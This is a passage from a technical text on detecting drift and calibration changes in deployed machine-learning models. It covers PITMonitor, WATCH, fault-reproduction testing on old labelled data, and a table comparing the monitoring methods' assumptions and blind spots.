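A model can become more overconfident without losing accuracy, which matters if a lender uses the model's predicted probabilities to set interest rates. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which detects changes in calibration. It needs a predicted distribution for each input and, later, the actual outcome.

For each outcome, PITMonitor computes the share of the predicted distribution that lies below it. If a model predicts a distribution of sales figures and the actual figure falls at its 90th percentile, the value is 0.9. For a well-calibrated model, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model becomes overconfident, too many fall near 0 or 1.

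PITMonitor ranks each value among the earlier ones and bets that the ranks will be uneven, as conformal martingales do. It starts a new gambler with each outcome, but unlike the e-detectors described earlier, it gives them shrinking stakes of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The stakes add up to 1, which preserves the lifetime limit on false alarms, but the small later stakes make late changes harder to detect. A gambler who starts at outcome 2,500 would have to multiply its stake by about 125 million to trigger an alarm alone at the 5% level.

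Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, with a change after 2,500 outcomes. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 outcomes for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that affected only part of the input space at first. ADWIN, which tracks the model's errors, had fewer false alarms (0.9%) and detected more of the changes (99.1%). Its average delays were also shorter, at 27, 27 and 115 outcomes respectively. PITMonitor's advantages are its guarantee and its estimate of when the change began, which was off by 1.2 outcomes on average for abrupt changes.

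PITMonitor also raises alarms when calibration improves, so after an alarm the team has to check which way the values moved. It raises no alarm for a model that was badly calibrated from the start and stays equally bad. The guarantee assumes independent values from an unchanging distribution, and a seasonal pattern in the model's errors could violate that assumption.

Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that ordinary conformal martingales can raise alarms on harmless shifts. WATCH, a 2025 monitor that Oda included in the comparison described earlier, addresses this by weighting past examples to match the current inputs. For instance, if the phone share of applications rises from 50% to 80%, each past phone application gets a weight of 1.6 and each desktop one 0.4. The weighted ranks then stay uniform under pure covariate shift, so an alarm points to a change in P(Y|X). WATCH has to estimate these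 weights, and weighting cannot help if production contains inputs that the past data lack. It also needs labels to detect concept drift.

### Testing the model under reproduced faults

All of these methods estimate whether the model has become worse, but not which repair would help. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) describes a method that estimates both without new labels, by recreating current conditions on old labelled data. It needs records from the pipeline, such as which table joins failed and how old each stored value was. The procedure is:

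1. Introduce the observed faults into the old data, for instance by deleting users' ages at the rate at which they are now missing.
2. Give more weight to the kinds of user who have become more common, judging this only from features that the faults have not affected.
3. Run the model on the altered data and score it against the old labels. This estimates its current performance.
4. Remove one fault and score the model again. The difference estimates the gain from repairing that fault.

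Faults and changes in the population must be separated because they call for different calculations. The paper tests this on the music service from the earlier example, measuring performance by the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of departing subscribers that the model catches. Reweighting the old data estimated the F1 score to within 0.01 when users really became less active. When a failed join recorded active users as inactive, reweighting was off by 0.16, a larger error than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

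The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when features were missing and the population had also changed.

| Data | Assume no change | Reweight only | Reproduce faults and reweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve standard datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Music subscribers | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

For the loans, however, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score. The main experiments also used simulated faults and assumed that the team had identified all of them. With four faults at once, the estimates became steadily worse as more faults went unidentified.

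A twelve-week simulation with the music service shows how a team might use the method. In week 6, a join was failing for many users, but fixing it would have helped little. An error in how the pipeline recorded payment methods looked smaller but was doing more harm, and the method correctly ranked it first. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have identified fewer of the users who left.

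The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The simulated faults did not cause this fall, and the paper does not establish what did. The method assumes that users with the same unaffected features behave as they did before, so it cannot detect concept drift.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | New labels | Guarantee | Main assumption | Blind spot |
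|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelled sample | About 250 per test for a rise from 10% to 15% | Chosen false-alarm rate and power per test | The sample is representative | Harm to small groups |
| ATC | None | None in general | The old confidence threshold still works | Confident mistakes, new subtypes |
| Detectron | None | False-alarm rate per batch if the inputs are unchanged | Harm occurs where the training data leave the answer open | Concept drift, overly simple models |
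| D3M | None | False-alarm rate per batch if the inputs are unchanged | Harmful shifts increase disagreement | Concept drift, confident mistakes |
| Predicted errors | None | Lifetime limit on false alarms | Wrong flags do not become more common | New kinds of error |
| Running bound | Some or all | Lifetime limit for any harmless shift | Labelled inputs are representative | Late changes, rises just above the tolerance |
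| Running bound with artificial labels | A few at each step | The same lifetime limit | Labelled inputs are representative | The same, with somewhat shorter delays |
| PITMonitor | All | Lifetime limit while calibration is stable | Independent outcomes | Poor calibration from the start |
| WATCH | All | Lifetime limit if the weights are right | Past data cover the new inputs | Errors that rise under pure covariate shift |
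| Reproduced faults | None | None | The team knows the faults, and similar users behave as before | Concept drift, unknown faults |

A team that can label 50 random inputs a day should probably start by doing that, and add artificial labels if it has a good labelling model. A lender that must wait two years for outcomes can reasonably use ATC or the predicted-error monitor until then. It can store each month's estimate and compare it with the true error rate once the outcomes arrive, to learn how far to trust the method on its own loans.
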